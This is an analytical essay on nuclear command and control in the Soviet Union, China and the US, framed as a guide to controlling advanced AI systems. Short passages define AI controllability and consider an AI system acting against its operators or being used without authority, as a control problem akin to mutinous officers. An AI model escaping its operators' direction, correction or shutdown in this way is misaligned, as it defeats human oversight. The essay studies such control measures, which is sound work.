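# Preventing unauthorized nuclear use in autocracies and democracies as a guide to AI control

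## The always/never dilemma and the means of preventing unauthorized nuclear use

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to manage and fire its nuclear weapons. It must ensure that the weapons work when the leadership orders their use, even during an attack, and that they are never used without such an order. Efforts to meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet, and nuclear states have balanced the two differently.

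Writers on the Cold War have often judged that the Soviet Union worried more than the United States about unauthorized nuclear use. In *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, De Andreis and Calogero (1995) traced this concern to the "centralized and over-suspicious character" of the Soviet leadership. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) includes China among the states whose leaders keep the ability to launch to themselves until late in a conflict.

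If the pattern is real, regime type is an obvious possible explanation. Regime type means whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy and, among autocracies, whether one person, a party or the military rules. A ruler who can lose power to his own army has an extra reason to lock up its most powerful weapons. By the same reasoning, autocracies might invest more than democracies or private companies in keeping advanced AI systems under control. The nuclear record is a sensible place to test this reasoning because autocracies and democracies have both held nuclear weapons for decades, and both have had to accept slower or less certain use in exchange for control. AI has no record of comparable length. Anyone who wants to use the nuclear record to forecast what governments and companies will do with AI must first establish whether the Soviet Union and China really did put more weight on control,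 and whether regime type was the reason.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the conflict its usual name, the always/never dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) explained why neither requirement can be dropped. "Always" is necessary for deterrence, because an adversary who believes that a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. "Never" is necessary because a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization.

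His example of the trade-off is predelegation, which means giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Predelegation frustrates an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership, but it also raises the chance that an officer fires without authority or in the confusion of battle. In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Milan reproduces a blunter verdict from the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan thought American politicians had demanded the impossible by expecting their military commands to be ready to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at any time, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorized launch.

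Specialists use "negative control" for measures that prevent use without proper authority and "positive control" for measures that ensure use when it is properly ordered. De Andreis and Calogero describe an inherent tension between the two, because the more a state guards against improper or hasty use, the longer proper use takes. This tendency is strong but not absolute. Feaver told the senators that earlier generations had found improvements that did not worsen the dilemma, and he recommended spending on whatever gives a president more time to decide, such as better communications with advisers.

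The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines use control as the systems, devices and procedures that both allow timely authorized use and block or delay an unauthorized detonation. The order also uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorized act, such as sabotage, that would stop a weapon from working when its owners need it.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes nuclear forces that fail safe from those that fail deadly. A force that fails safe does nothing without an order from the top leadership. In a force that fails deadly, the people who hold the weapons can still fire them after an enemy has killed the leaders or cut communications. Under assertive control, only the top leadership is able to use the weapons, and the force fails safe. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders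 are able to use them, and the force can fail deadly. Feaver uses "fail impotent" to describe the danger of going so far toward safety that the force can no longer carry out a genuine order.

The word "able" in these definitions refers to physical ability, which is distinct from authority. A government can withhold permission to use a weapon while leaving the physical ability in place. Narang gives the example of American ballistic-missile submarines in the Cold War, whose crews could have fired their missiles after losing contact with Washington, whether or not their orders allowed it. A government can also promise a commander authority while withholding the code he would need. Judging how tightly a state controls its weapons therefore requires looking at both authority and ability.

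Arceneaux classifies states by when they hand over the ability to launch, which every state must do at some point if anyone is to fire. He and Narang both object that a simple two-way division hides this timing. In Arceneaux's scheme, delegative states hand over the ability in peacetime, with weapons assembled and few or no locks. Assertive states wait until late in a crisis and typically combine centralized procedures, dispersed components and extensive locks. Conditional control falls between the two: leaders hold the weapons tightly in peacetime and release them early in a crisis. Such a state looks assertive in peacetime, which is a good reason to distrust judgments based on peacetime arrangements alone.

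### Unauthorized, accidental and reckless use

Arceneaux defines unauthorized use as any use by the weapons' custodians without proper approval from the political leadership. This includes both an officer who deliberately bypasses the chain of command and one who fires without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun his position. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, use a wider category that includes people outside the state and weapons that have been lost, stolen or diverted. The distinction matters because a lock that stops a thief will usually stop a mutinous officer too, so the presence of a lock does not show whether a government was worried about theft or about its own forces.

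Weapon designers must prevent nuclear explosions that nobody intends, such as one caused by a dropped bomb or an aircraft fire. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, explains how American designers do this. They enclose the parts that cause detonation in a barrier against stray electrical energy. Energy can pass through the barrier only at switches called stronglinks, which respond to a unique pattern of pulses that lightning or static will not produce. Nearby are weaklinks, parts that the weapon needs to explode and that fail early in heat or shock, so a fire disables the weapon before the fire can defeat the barrier. Sensors also keep the weapon from arming until it has undergone the motions of a real flight.

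The department limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling signals to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. The Department of Energy repeats these limits in its order but publishes no such figure for deliberate unauthorized use. Its detailed requirements for preventing such use concern how long the equipment must delay an intruder, and it keeps those times secret. Outsiders can therefore check US requirements for preventing accidental detonation far more exactly than those for preventing unauthorized use.

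An order to use nuclear weapons can be terrible and still valid. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons and defines deliberate unauthorized use to include a detonation that the president has not authorized. A presidential order therefore cannot be unauthorized in this sense, however rash it is. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* also observes that this power is concentrated in one person, who alone can order the use of these weapons.

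A leader can also give a valid order by mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes two preventable disasters that can follow a warning of attack. The president might hold back out of uncertainty when the attack is real, or launch a response that can't be recalled when it is false. Few of the controls that restrain a missile crew help once a false alarm has persuaded the president, so a state with flawless control over its officers could still destroy one city or several hundred because its leader misread a radar report.

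### The main safeguards

Under separate custody, one organization guards the warheads while another operates the missiles or aircraft. In the Soviet Union, the defense ministry's 12th Main Directorate stored many of the warheads this way. A missile commander acting alone has no warheads and the guards have no means of delivering them, so anyone planning an unauthorized launch has to win over people in both organizations. However, a genuine order also has to reach both, and a breakdown in either one delays the launch.

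Separating warheads means storing them away from missiles or aircraft in peacetime. It is distinct from custody, since a single unit could be responsible for both and still keep its warheads in a separate bunker. Distance is an unusually robust safeguard because it works against an entire crew acting together and cannot be bypassed with a stolen password. De Andreis and Calogero add that separation protects against fires in a missile's fuel and against a hasty misreading of the enemy's intentions. Most other safeguards lack that last benefit, which comes from slowing the leader as well as the crew. Because a government might separate its warheads for any of these reasons, separation is weak evidence that it fears a mutiny.

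Storing warheads apart from missiles also slows a legitimate launch, because the same time and distance stand in the way. States that separate the two in peacetime may have to reunite them just as tension peaks, and Arceneaux warns that an adversary may mistake this activity for preparations to attack. Reuniting them also removes the protection that separation provided against unauthorized use.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It lets a government leave a complete weapon with people it does not fully trust, or in a place that an enemy might overrun. Modern versions allow only a limited number of attempts. A PAL uses an enabling code, which physically releases the weapon, so the crew cannot decide on its own to fire. An authorizing code only proves to the crew that an order is genuine, and a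 crew determined to fire can ignore the lack of one.

A lock delays an authorized launch until the code arrives. If the enemy has destroyed the headquarters that held the code, or cut its link to the crew, the code may never arrive. Locks also do not rule out unauthorized use. Narang points out that specialists have always treated PALs as devices that only delay it. The Department of Energy's order supports him. It directs researchers to pursue technology that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon, which implies that such technology does not yet exist.

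The two-person rule, a cheaper safeguard, requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Launches can require more people. De Andreis and Calogero put the minimum in Soviet and Russian land-based missile control centers at three. The rule stops a lone madman or traitor but does little against a crew whose members agree to use a weapon without authorization.

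The two-person rule adds almost no time to a launch, but it gives each participant something close to a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in 1,000 would fire without orders and one in 100 would refuse a genuine order. With two officers who decide independently, the chance of a rogue launch falls to one in a million, while the chance that at least one refuses a genuine order rises to about two in 100. Officers who work in the same bunker and share a grievance do not decide independently, so the real reduction in the risk of a rogue launch is smaller.

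Vetting is meant to keep dangerous people away from the weapons. In the American program, officials carry out a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of professional qualifications and an interview. They keep evaluating people after admitting them and remove those who no longer meet the standards. Vetting does not slow a launch, but it shrinks the pool of people who can staff the force. It also works only as well as the examiners judge character, which makes it the hardest of these measures to assess from outside.

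The safeguards compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, the Department of Defense bars anyone with access to the most sensitive information on how to bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. The safeguards also depend on the people who work under them, since a lock offers no real protection if everyone on the base has memorized its code. Feaver described what scholars call the paradox of control: the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand.

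In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the four American standards for nuclear safety and control had not changed in substance since 1960. The new version extends them to unauthorized access by digital means. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that the event won't happen.

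### When a safeguard is worth having

Prevention is a matter of degree, so a government has to decide how much of it to put in place. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates this decision.

Suppose that a government is considering a new lock. The lock lowers the yearly chance of unauthorized use by some amount, *d*. It also raises the chance that retaliation fails once an attack has come, by an amount *f*. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack, *U* the cost of an unauthorized use, and *R* the cost of a failed retaliation. The lock pays if

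*d* × *U* > *a* × *f* × *R*

or, put another way, if *U*/*R* is greater than *a* × *f*/*d*.

Suppose the lock cuts the yearly chance of unauthorized use from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so that *d* is 0.0009, and raises the chance that retaliation fails from 1% to 5%, so that *f* is 0.04. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the lock adds 0.0004 to the yearly chance of a failed retaliation. The lock is then worth having if an unauthorized use would do more than about 0.44 (0.0004 / 0.0009) times as much harm as a failed retaliation.

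If the chance of an attack rises to 5% a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 2.2. A government that regards the two disasters as equally bad should therefore fit the lock at the earlier, lower chance of attack but not at 5%, even though its constitution, officers and technology are the same in both cases.

The model overstates the case for the lock in at least two ways. First, it treats the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas Feaver's argument for the "always" side is that a force that looks easy to paralyze invites attack. If knowledge of the lock raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, the yearly chance of a failed retaliation would rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the threshold from 0.44 to 1, even without counting the harm from the extra attacks. Second, it ignores workarounds, which would reduce the lock's benefit. If crews found shortcuts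 and the chance of unauthorized use fell only to 5 in 10,000, the threshold at the original 1% chance of attack would be 0.8.

Nobody knows the true probabilities. A state with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of unauthorized use would get through eighty years without one about 92% of the time, and a state with a 1 in 10,000 chance would do so about 99% of the time. Eighty years without unauthorized use is consistent with both rates, so leaders have to act on what they believe and fear.

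Three accounts could then explain why some states control their weapons more tightly than others. *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, by Feaver, offers a general theory of this choice. The first account holds that autocrats consider unauthorized use worse than elected leaders do, because officers who can fire a nuclear weapon on their own can also threaten the ruler with it. The second holds that control depends on military threat, so any government, whatever its regime, will loosen control when it fears a sudden attack and tighten it when it feels more secure. The third holds that rulers consider only harm to themselves, so an autocrat will guard closely against his own officers but take much less care to avoid mistakes of his own that would harm others.

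Each account leads to a different forecast about AI controllability. Controllability is how far those in charge of an AI system can direct, correct and stop it, and can prevent it from acting, or others from using it, without their authority. Engineers have begun to write standards for parts of this. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from two international standards bodies, covers how to observe and change a system's state, and the process and cost of transferring control. An outsider who steals an AI system, or an employee who uses it for private ends, poses much the same problem as a thief or a mutinous officer with a warhead. A system that acts against its operators' wishes poses a problem that warheads do not, because a warhead has no behavior of its own to correct.

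## The view that rulers who fear their own forces control weapons most tightly, and the Soviet evidence

The argument from fear of insiders starts from the premise that most autocrats who fall are removed by insiders. An elected leader who loses support can usually expect to be voted out, but an autocrat does not face that kind of election, and the people best placed to remove him are those around him. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. In August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev's defense minister joined the head of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in a coup that isolated Gorbachev for three days. Two Soviet cases cannot establish the premise, but the rest of the argument requires only that a ruler believe it.

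A general who can fire a nuclear weapon on his own gains leverage even if he never fires it. He could threaten the capital, refuse to be dismissed, or bargain with foreign governments without the ruler's consent. He could also drag the country into a war that would end the regime. An elected leader has as much reason to fear such a war, but less reason to fear the other threats.

The simple model of a lock on a nuclear weapon can include this personal stake. Let *s* be the amount by which the lock lowers the yearly chance that an insider turns a nuclear weapon against the ruler, and let *V* be what losing power in that way would cost him. The lock then pays if

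*d* × *U* + *s* × *V* > *a* × *f* × *R*

In the earlier example with a 5% yearly chance of attack, the lock was not worth having. Counting each disaster as 1, it reduced the expected yearly harm from unauthorized use by 0.0009 but raised the expected yearly harm from failed retaliation by 0.002. Now suppose the lock also cuts the yearly chance of a nuclear-armed coup from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, so that *s* is 0.002. The ruler will want the lock if he considers losing power more than 0.55 times as bad as a failed retaliation. Many autocrats would put it higher, since losing power can mean death. Such a ruler would adopt negative control at a level of military danger where an elected leader with the same officers and technology would not.

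Extending the argument to AI takes a further inference, so the conclusion about AI can be no better supported than the nuclear argument. An AI system that can run cyberattacks, direct drones or watch officials gives whoever commands it some of the power an army would. By the same reasoning, a ruler who locks up warheads because he fears a general should restrict who can give such a system orders and keep the means of shutting it off, even if this makes the system slower or weaker. If he came to see the system itself as a possible rival, he would also accept the same losses to keep it from acting without orders.

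That argument is weakest in assuming that a nuclear weapon would be useful in a coup. Plotters have to arrest the ruler, control the broadcasts and persuade other units to stay in their barracks, and an intercontinental missile doesn't help with any of these. A nuclear bomb or artillery shell stored near the capital is a more plausible threat. If fear of insiders shaped Soviet practice, we would expect the leadership to have kept warheads out of the army's hands and to have controlled most tightly the small, movable weapons that a plotter could use inside the country.

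### Who held the warheads

In the early years the security police were involved in almost every part of the Soviet nuclear program. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes a program under Lavrenti Beria, the security chief, with police generals in key posts at laboratories and factories. By 1947 some 1,400 police guards protected the new warhead design center at Sarov. Bukharin explains that the police had this role because the program had the highest priority and demanded absolute secrecy, and because they had money, materials, prison labor and a reputation for getting things done. The army has little place in his explanation. The guards and the closed cities were there to keep out foreign spies.

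Beria's career also shows a problem for a ruler who fears insiders, since the police are insiders too. After Stalin died in 1953, the new leaders executed Beria and purged many of his officers. That June they reorganized the program as the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which came to resemble the other arms industry ministries.

Soldiers had begun to take over the finished weapons by then. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler 1999) traces the 12th Main Directorate to a department that the defense ministry set up in September 1947 to study American nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the ministry turned the department into a main directorate in charge of testing, stockpiling and operating nuclear weapons. The industry handed over the last of the finished warheads in the 1950s, but the exact date is less clear. The growth of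 the depots gives a rough idea. American intelligence counted about six storage sites in the middle of the decade and about 24 by the end of 1958.

According to Handler, the directorate became part of the Strategic Rocket Forces in 1959 and returned to the ministry proper in 1974. If so, the main custodian of Soviet warheads belonged for fifteen years to the service that would have fired the largest missiles, which is odd if Soviet leaders were determined to keep the two apart. The dates may overstate the change. In his memoir, *The War was Averted*, Nikolai Beloborodov, who headed the Soviet nuclear arsenal in Cuba, refers to the ministry's 12th Main Directorate when describing the events of 1962.

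The directorate never controlled every depot. It ran the large central ones, while the army, navy, air force, air defense forces and rocket forces ran their own regional and front-line depots. The central depots were closed even to senior local commanders. Saichuk's *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"* reproduces a 1964 report in which the staff of the Kyiv Military District admitted that it had no accurate data on the real names and locations of the directorate's units in its territory. The service depots offered less of this protection because the unit that kept the warheads and the unit that would fire them, though separate, answered to the same service.

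Western writers on Soviet command and control, including Stephen Meyer and Bruce Blair, have often said that the KGB had custody of the warheads. Handler quotes a 1974 book on the KGB by the journalist John Barron, who wrote that the KGB kept custody until the late 1960s, when the military finally convinced the leadership that atomic weapons would be impractical in an internal struggle. If correct, Barron's account would be the best evidence for the argument from fear of insiders, because it includes the leadership's motive as well as the fact of KGB custody.

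Better sources do not support this claim. In the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1963), a raw intelligence report, an unnamed source with information up to mid-1961 said that the army's artillery directorate stored and maintained the warheads. The KGB guarded the depots, controlled their security and escorted warheads to the units receiving them. Handler credits much the same account to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain. The details match so closely that both accounts probably come from one witness. An American intelligence estimate of 1965 also placed the army's warheads in defense ministry depots. Beloborodov, who was there, says the 12th Main Directorate was in charge of storing, moving and releasing the warheads for Cuba. In his account of the loading, the KGB's main role was to control the secure area where the trains arrived.

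The evidence supports only a much weaker version of the claim that the KGB had custody of the weapons. The security police ran and guarded the weapons program until 1953. Around 1960 the KGB probably guarded and escorted warheads that the defense ministry kept. Later, soldiers also did much of the guarding. Saichuk describes a central depot near Kyiv with its own guard battalion and electrified fences. De Andreis and Calogero add that the KGB ran secure communications for the nuclear forces. There is no solid evidence that the KGB held the stockpile instead of the army once the defense ministry had its depots.

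The reduced claim still supports the argument somewhat. A KGB guard at the gate meant an army commander could not collect a warhead without the consent of a rival organization. The CIA's source also said that units could receive warheads only if the Communist Party's Central Committee authorized it through the defense minister, and that front commanders would have no stocks at their disposal.

An incident in Saichuk's account suggests how such rules worked in practice. In peacetime, a depot could issue warheads only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. In 1975 General Kulikov, who held that post, visited a missile regiment and told the officers to have four warheads brought over. The head of the depot refused because the order was not in writing, and Kulikov conceded that the refusal was right.

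The other incident, in Belarus a year later, is less reassuring. General Armenopolov, who commanded the 28th Army, entered a warhead depot with a party that included people the counterintelligence officer had not approved. He found the transport in disrepair and ordered six warheads delivered to a missile brigade within four hours. The counterintelligence officer accused him of abusing his authority and threatened to report him. Armenopolov posted his chief of signals at the console to stop anyone from calling the military district or Moscow. No warhead reached the brigade, because 90 percent of the loading vehicles had flat tires and nobody could get a vehicle out of the park in 14 hours. The army's military council then dismissed the officers in charge of the depot and the vehicles. The story rests largely on Armenopolov's own telling. If it is accurate, an army commander overrode the local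 KGB officer and cut him off from his superiors, and bad maintenance kept the warheads in place.

### Separation, codes and readiness

For roughly the first decade of the Soviet program, the military stored all nuclear warheads separately from their missiles and aircraft. The CIA's source said troops would bring warhead and missile together at a forward assembly point only after a decision to use nuclear weapons. Handler cites a 1969 magazine report that put the distance at up to 50 miles.

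He suggests that technical, command and political reasons all played a part. The technical reason was strong because crews could not keep the early liquid-fueled missiles ready to fire for long, so a warhead already in place would have saved little time. In the model's terms, *f* was small and keeping warheads separate added little delay. Once engineers learned to store the fuel in the missile and put the missiles in silos, separation would have delayed a launch much more, and the leadership gave it up for the weapons that mattered most. By the end of the Cold War, long-range missiles on land and in submarines carried their warheads in peacetime, as did naval weapons at sea. Air force bombs and the army's short-range missiles and shells stayed in storage. A government mainly worried about enemy attack would have made the same change at about the same time.

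Codes partly replaced distance as a safeguard against unauthorized launch. According to De Andreis and Calogero, the crew of a land-based missile first needed a preliminary command from the top and then a set of enabling codes. The crew had three tries to enter the codes, with a few seconds between them, before the equipment locked them out. A command post near Moscow automatically received a report of any unauthorized attempt and could deactivate the missiles remotely. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a similar account, in which the preliminary command connects the links of the system and the later launch order carries the release codes.

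The job of arming bombs carried by aircraft was also divided. The arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), cites a navigator who served near Khabarovsk in 1991. The navigator recalled that a team from the storage depot had to carry out the first arming step before takeoff, and the crew would complete the process in flight.

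Sources disagree about whether Soviet submarine crews could launch nuclear weapons on their own. De Andreis and Calogero believe that these crews, like crews on land, had to wait for codes from outside, while American submarine crews had theirs on board. If they are right, submarines are the clearest contrast between the two countries. But Bruno Tertrais, in his introduction to the same 2013 volume, writes that until the early 1990s both Soviet and American submarine commanders were technically able to launch without outside input. On his account, both countries ran the same risk with submarine weapons, which are the hardest to supervise.

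The distribution of locks across the Soviet arsenal fits poorly with the argument that rulers who fear insiders control weapons most tightly. A Russian specialist whom De Andreis and Calogero cite reported that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical blocking devices or none at all. These small weapons were the ones a plotter could most easily have used at home, yet the elaborate codes were on the intercontinental missiles, which would have been of little use to him. A defender of the argument can reply that the tactical warheads sat in depots, where walls and guards served the same purpose as locks. This reply is fair for the central depots but weaker for those the services ran themselves.

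De Andreis and Calogero also judge that the Soviet Union kept almost every category of its nuclear forces at a lower level of alert than the American equivalent. Low alert makes unauthorized use harder, but Soviet planners had another reason for it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, they assumed that a serious crisis would precede any nuclear war, giving them time to disperse mobile missiles, send submarines to sea and load the bombers. They also designed the system to survive a surprise attack, but considered an unprovoked one very unlikely. A government that expects a warning can keep its forces less ready even if it trusts its officers.

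The Soviet military most plainly sacrificed readiness for control through secrecy. Saichuk writes that Bulgarian forces trained for years to carry Soviet warheads to their missiles by Mi-4 helicopter. The Mi-4 could not lift them, but nobody had told the Bulgarians what a warhead weighed, and they found out almost by accident. In a 1979 exercise in the Odessa district, planners chose an inconspicuous meeting point for the missile troops and the warhead convoy. The two groups got lost, had too few radios to find each other and missed the signal to hand over the warheads. These are the kinds of problems to expect if the argument is right, though keeping secrets from foreign spies would have caused them just as well.

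### Cuba in 1962

The Soviet deployment in Cuba tested all these arrangements far from Moscow and under threat of invasion. After the crisis, Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky ordered the tactical warheads home in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962). Pavlov was the code name of General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island. The telegram listed 6 bombs, 12 warheads for Luna short-range rockets and 80 for cruise missiles.

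Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found that the nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards against unauthorized use. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, believes, however, that officers there needed codes from Moscow for some of the weapons, but it agrees with him about the tactical ones, which the unit commanders were physically able to fire. The barriers to unauthorized use of the tactical weapons were procedural. The 12th Main Directorate's specialists held the warheads in stores apart from the missiles, and Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of people all along the chain of command to get around the rules.

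Moscow came closer to loosening those rules than one would expect of leaders preoccupied with control. Khrushchev at first seriously considered putting Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Luna rockets and nuclear-capable bombers, under Fidel Castro's command. Malinovsky considered giving Pliyev advance authority to use tactical missiles against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defense. Malinovsky's staff prepared the order on September 8, 1962, but he did not sign it. General Anatoly Gribkov and other Soviet participants later said that Malinovsky had given the authority orally before the commanders left for Cuba. Historians still disagree about whether he did.

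The Presidium, the party's ruling body, discussed the question again during the crisis. Notes of the meeting, published in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin, record the idea of using tactical atomic weapons if American troops landed from the air, while holding back the strategic missiles until further orders. Kramer reports that cables of October 22 and 25 then forbade Pliyev to use any nuclear weapon without explicit authorization.

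On October 26 Pliyev told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for approval and for authority to prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests. In a telegram on October 27, Malinovsky repeated the ban and explicitly applied it to missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft.

Beloborodov recalls that after President Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22, his men nevertheless took "partial measures" to bring warheads nearer to the most remote combat units. On the nights of October 26 to 28, they unloaded more cruise-missile warheads from a ship and sent them to the units. In those same days, he and a group of officers watched the American warships from the shore near Mariel and decided that they would fight alongside the Cubans if war broke out. He estimates that the invaders would have had a ten-to-one advantage in conventional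 arms and that only tactical nuclear weapons could have stopped a mass landing. He adds that only madmen could start a nuclear war.

Nothing in this account suggests disloyalty to Khrushchev. Pliyev had the command because he was an old and close friend of both Khrushchev and Malinovsky, the kind of appointment a ruler who fears his own forces makes. He still asked for permission to prepare nuclear missiles when he and his men were in danger of being overrun. On October 27 Soviet air defense troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. The officers who broke that rule might also have broken the rules on using nuclear weapons.

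Fear of a war with the United States is enough to explain Moscow's refusals to Pliyev, and an elected government would have had the same fear. Someone who thinks autocrats control weapons out of fear of insiders could object that Cuba is not a fair test, since a short-range warhead in the Caribbean could not threaten anybody in the Kremlin. That would explain why the leadership sent the weapons without locks, but not why it refused Pliyev so firmly a few weeks later.

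Kramer argues that the crisis made Soviet leaders more determined to add technical locks to procedural rules, above all for weapons abroad. Afterward they kept exclusive control of the nuclear warheads in Eastern Europe. East Germany had some 16 storage sites, and its government had no say over where they were or how the Soviets ran them. In a war, allied missiles and aircraft would have passed to direct Soviet command before they received warheads. Kramer notes that the most important documents are in Moscow and that his conclusions are tentative, but he describes a government that distrusted its allies and had learned from a near disaster how easily local commanders could act without its approval.

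### Colonels and marshals

Looking back, De Andreis and Calogero had the impression that a suspicious Soviet leadership leaned toward negative control. This describes the Soviet system fairly well. The codes, central depots and lower alert levels all fit the description, although the locks on tactical weapons and the position of submarine crews do not. There is much less evidence that suspicion was the reason for these features, because they would also suit leaders who feared spies, accidents or an unwanted war.

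Some of the physical evidence points to fear of the enemy. American depots in Europe were conspicuous concrete structures with heavy defenses against intruders, while Soviet depots in East Germany blended into their surroundings. De Andreis and Calogero infer that Soviet planners worried much more about Western forces finding and targeting the sites than about terrorists getting in.

The arrangements for control at the top are even harder to reconcile with a ruler whose main fear was his generals. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that the Soviet leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had signaled a missile attack. To strike first, he needed officers at the central command post to generate that signal by hand, on an order from both him and the defense minister. The military leadership could therefore stop him from starting a nuclear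 war alone. Tertrais quotes a Russian expert who goes further, saying that the defense minister and the General Staff, not the political leadership, had always held real control over the weapons.

That may be too strong, given the Central Committee's authority over the release of warheads in the early 1960s and Moscow's handling of Pliyev. Still, a defense minister is much better placed to overthrow a government than a missile crew with a stolen launch code. If rulers tighten controls because they fear insiders, the controls should be tighter on officers with a better chance of seizing power. But in the late Soviet system, the crews had to wait for codes from above, and the defense minister helped to send them.

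## Why China keeps warheads apart from missiles

The Soviet Union stopped keeping warheads apart from its long-range missiles once it could keep the missiles fueled and ready in silos. China has had missiles in silos since the early 1980s but did not make the same change. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. Both countries had Communist rulers with reason to watch their generals, so fear of insiders alone cannot explain why only China kept its warheads separate.

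### Base 67 and the Central Military Commission

Base 67, formerly 22 Base, looks after the warheads. It is separate from the six bases that command the missile brigades, though all belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles and was called the Second Artillery until 2016. Base 67's main store is a set of tunnels in the Qinling mountains, in Taibai County in the central province of Shaanxi. Mark Stokes, in his chapter on China in the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, describes a guard battalion, infrared sensors, fingerprint checks and a computerized inventory of warheads.

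Each missile base also has its own smaller store. Stokes thought in 2013 that these stores held only a handful of warheads for any length of time, and that a transport regiment moved warheads between them and Taibai by rail and road.

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, oversees all of these units. According to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019), warheads may leave the central depot to join missiles only when the commission and the Politburo order a higher alert. The commission has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, while it commands the army, navy and air force through regional headquarters.

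Kristensen and colleagues describe six alert stages that other analysts have worked out. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once the commission sends a formal order, which comes in the sixth. Warheads would have to reach the missiles before then.

The arrangement has an obvious military drawback. Matthew Bruzzese, who studied it for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes the central depot as "a case of highly concentrated risk" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). A single narrow road leads in and out. From 2016 to 2021 the number of missile brigades grew by about 35%, mostly in units with nuclear or dual-use missiles, but the number of warhead support units did not grow to match. Bruzzese asks whether a system designed for a small arsenal might break down under prolonged demand in a crisis.

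The Chinese government has confirmed very little of this. In an April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, it said that command is highly centralized, that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, and that the Central Military Commission orders any increase. It has never published the size of its arsenal. Outsiders have pieced together the rest from army newspapers, satellite images and other documents, including a 2007 petition to a county government from retired soldiers of 22 Base in a dispute over radiation illness. Chinese military writers rarely use the word "warhead" in public, preferring "special equipment" or "national treasure."

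### The Cultural Revolution and the move to Taibai

Separate custody predates the turmoil that writers often use to explain it. In 1958 Mao Zedong had an infantry school survey sites for testing and storing nuclear weapons. Workers finished the first storage tunnel in 1964, near the weapons factory in the western province of Qinghai. China tested its first device that year but did not set up its missile force, the Second Artillery, until 1966. For two years there was no missile force to give the warheads to, and 22 Base answered first to the Central Military Commission and then to the commission in charge of defense science. The division between those who stored the warheads and those who would launch them seems to have begun as a by-product of how the program grew, but it is harder to explain why leaders preserved it.

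The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed "revisionists" in the party, began in 1966, and in September it split the engineers at the nuclear weapons factory into rival factions. In October the new Second Artillery fired a medium-range missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas, from Gansu province to a landing zone in western Xinjiang. The test worked, but Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear program, later wrote that if the warhead had exploded early or gone astray, the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate."

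Stokes writes that the test seemed unauthorized to some people. Nie's own account makes that hard to believe, since he called it a somewhat risky "assignment," a word the head of a program would not use for something his subordinates did without his knowledge. The episode does show that political pressure could push the leadership into taking a risk with a nuclear weapon that it might otherwise have refused, and keeping warheads away from missile crews does not protect against that.

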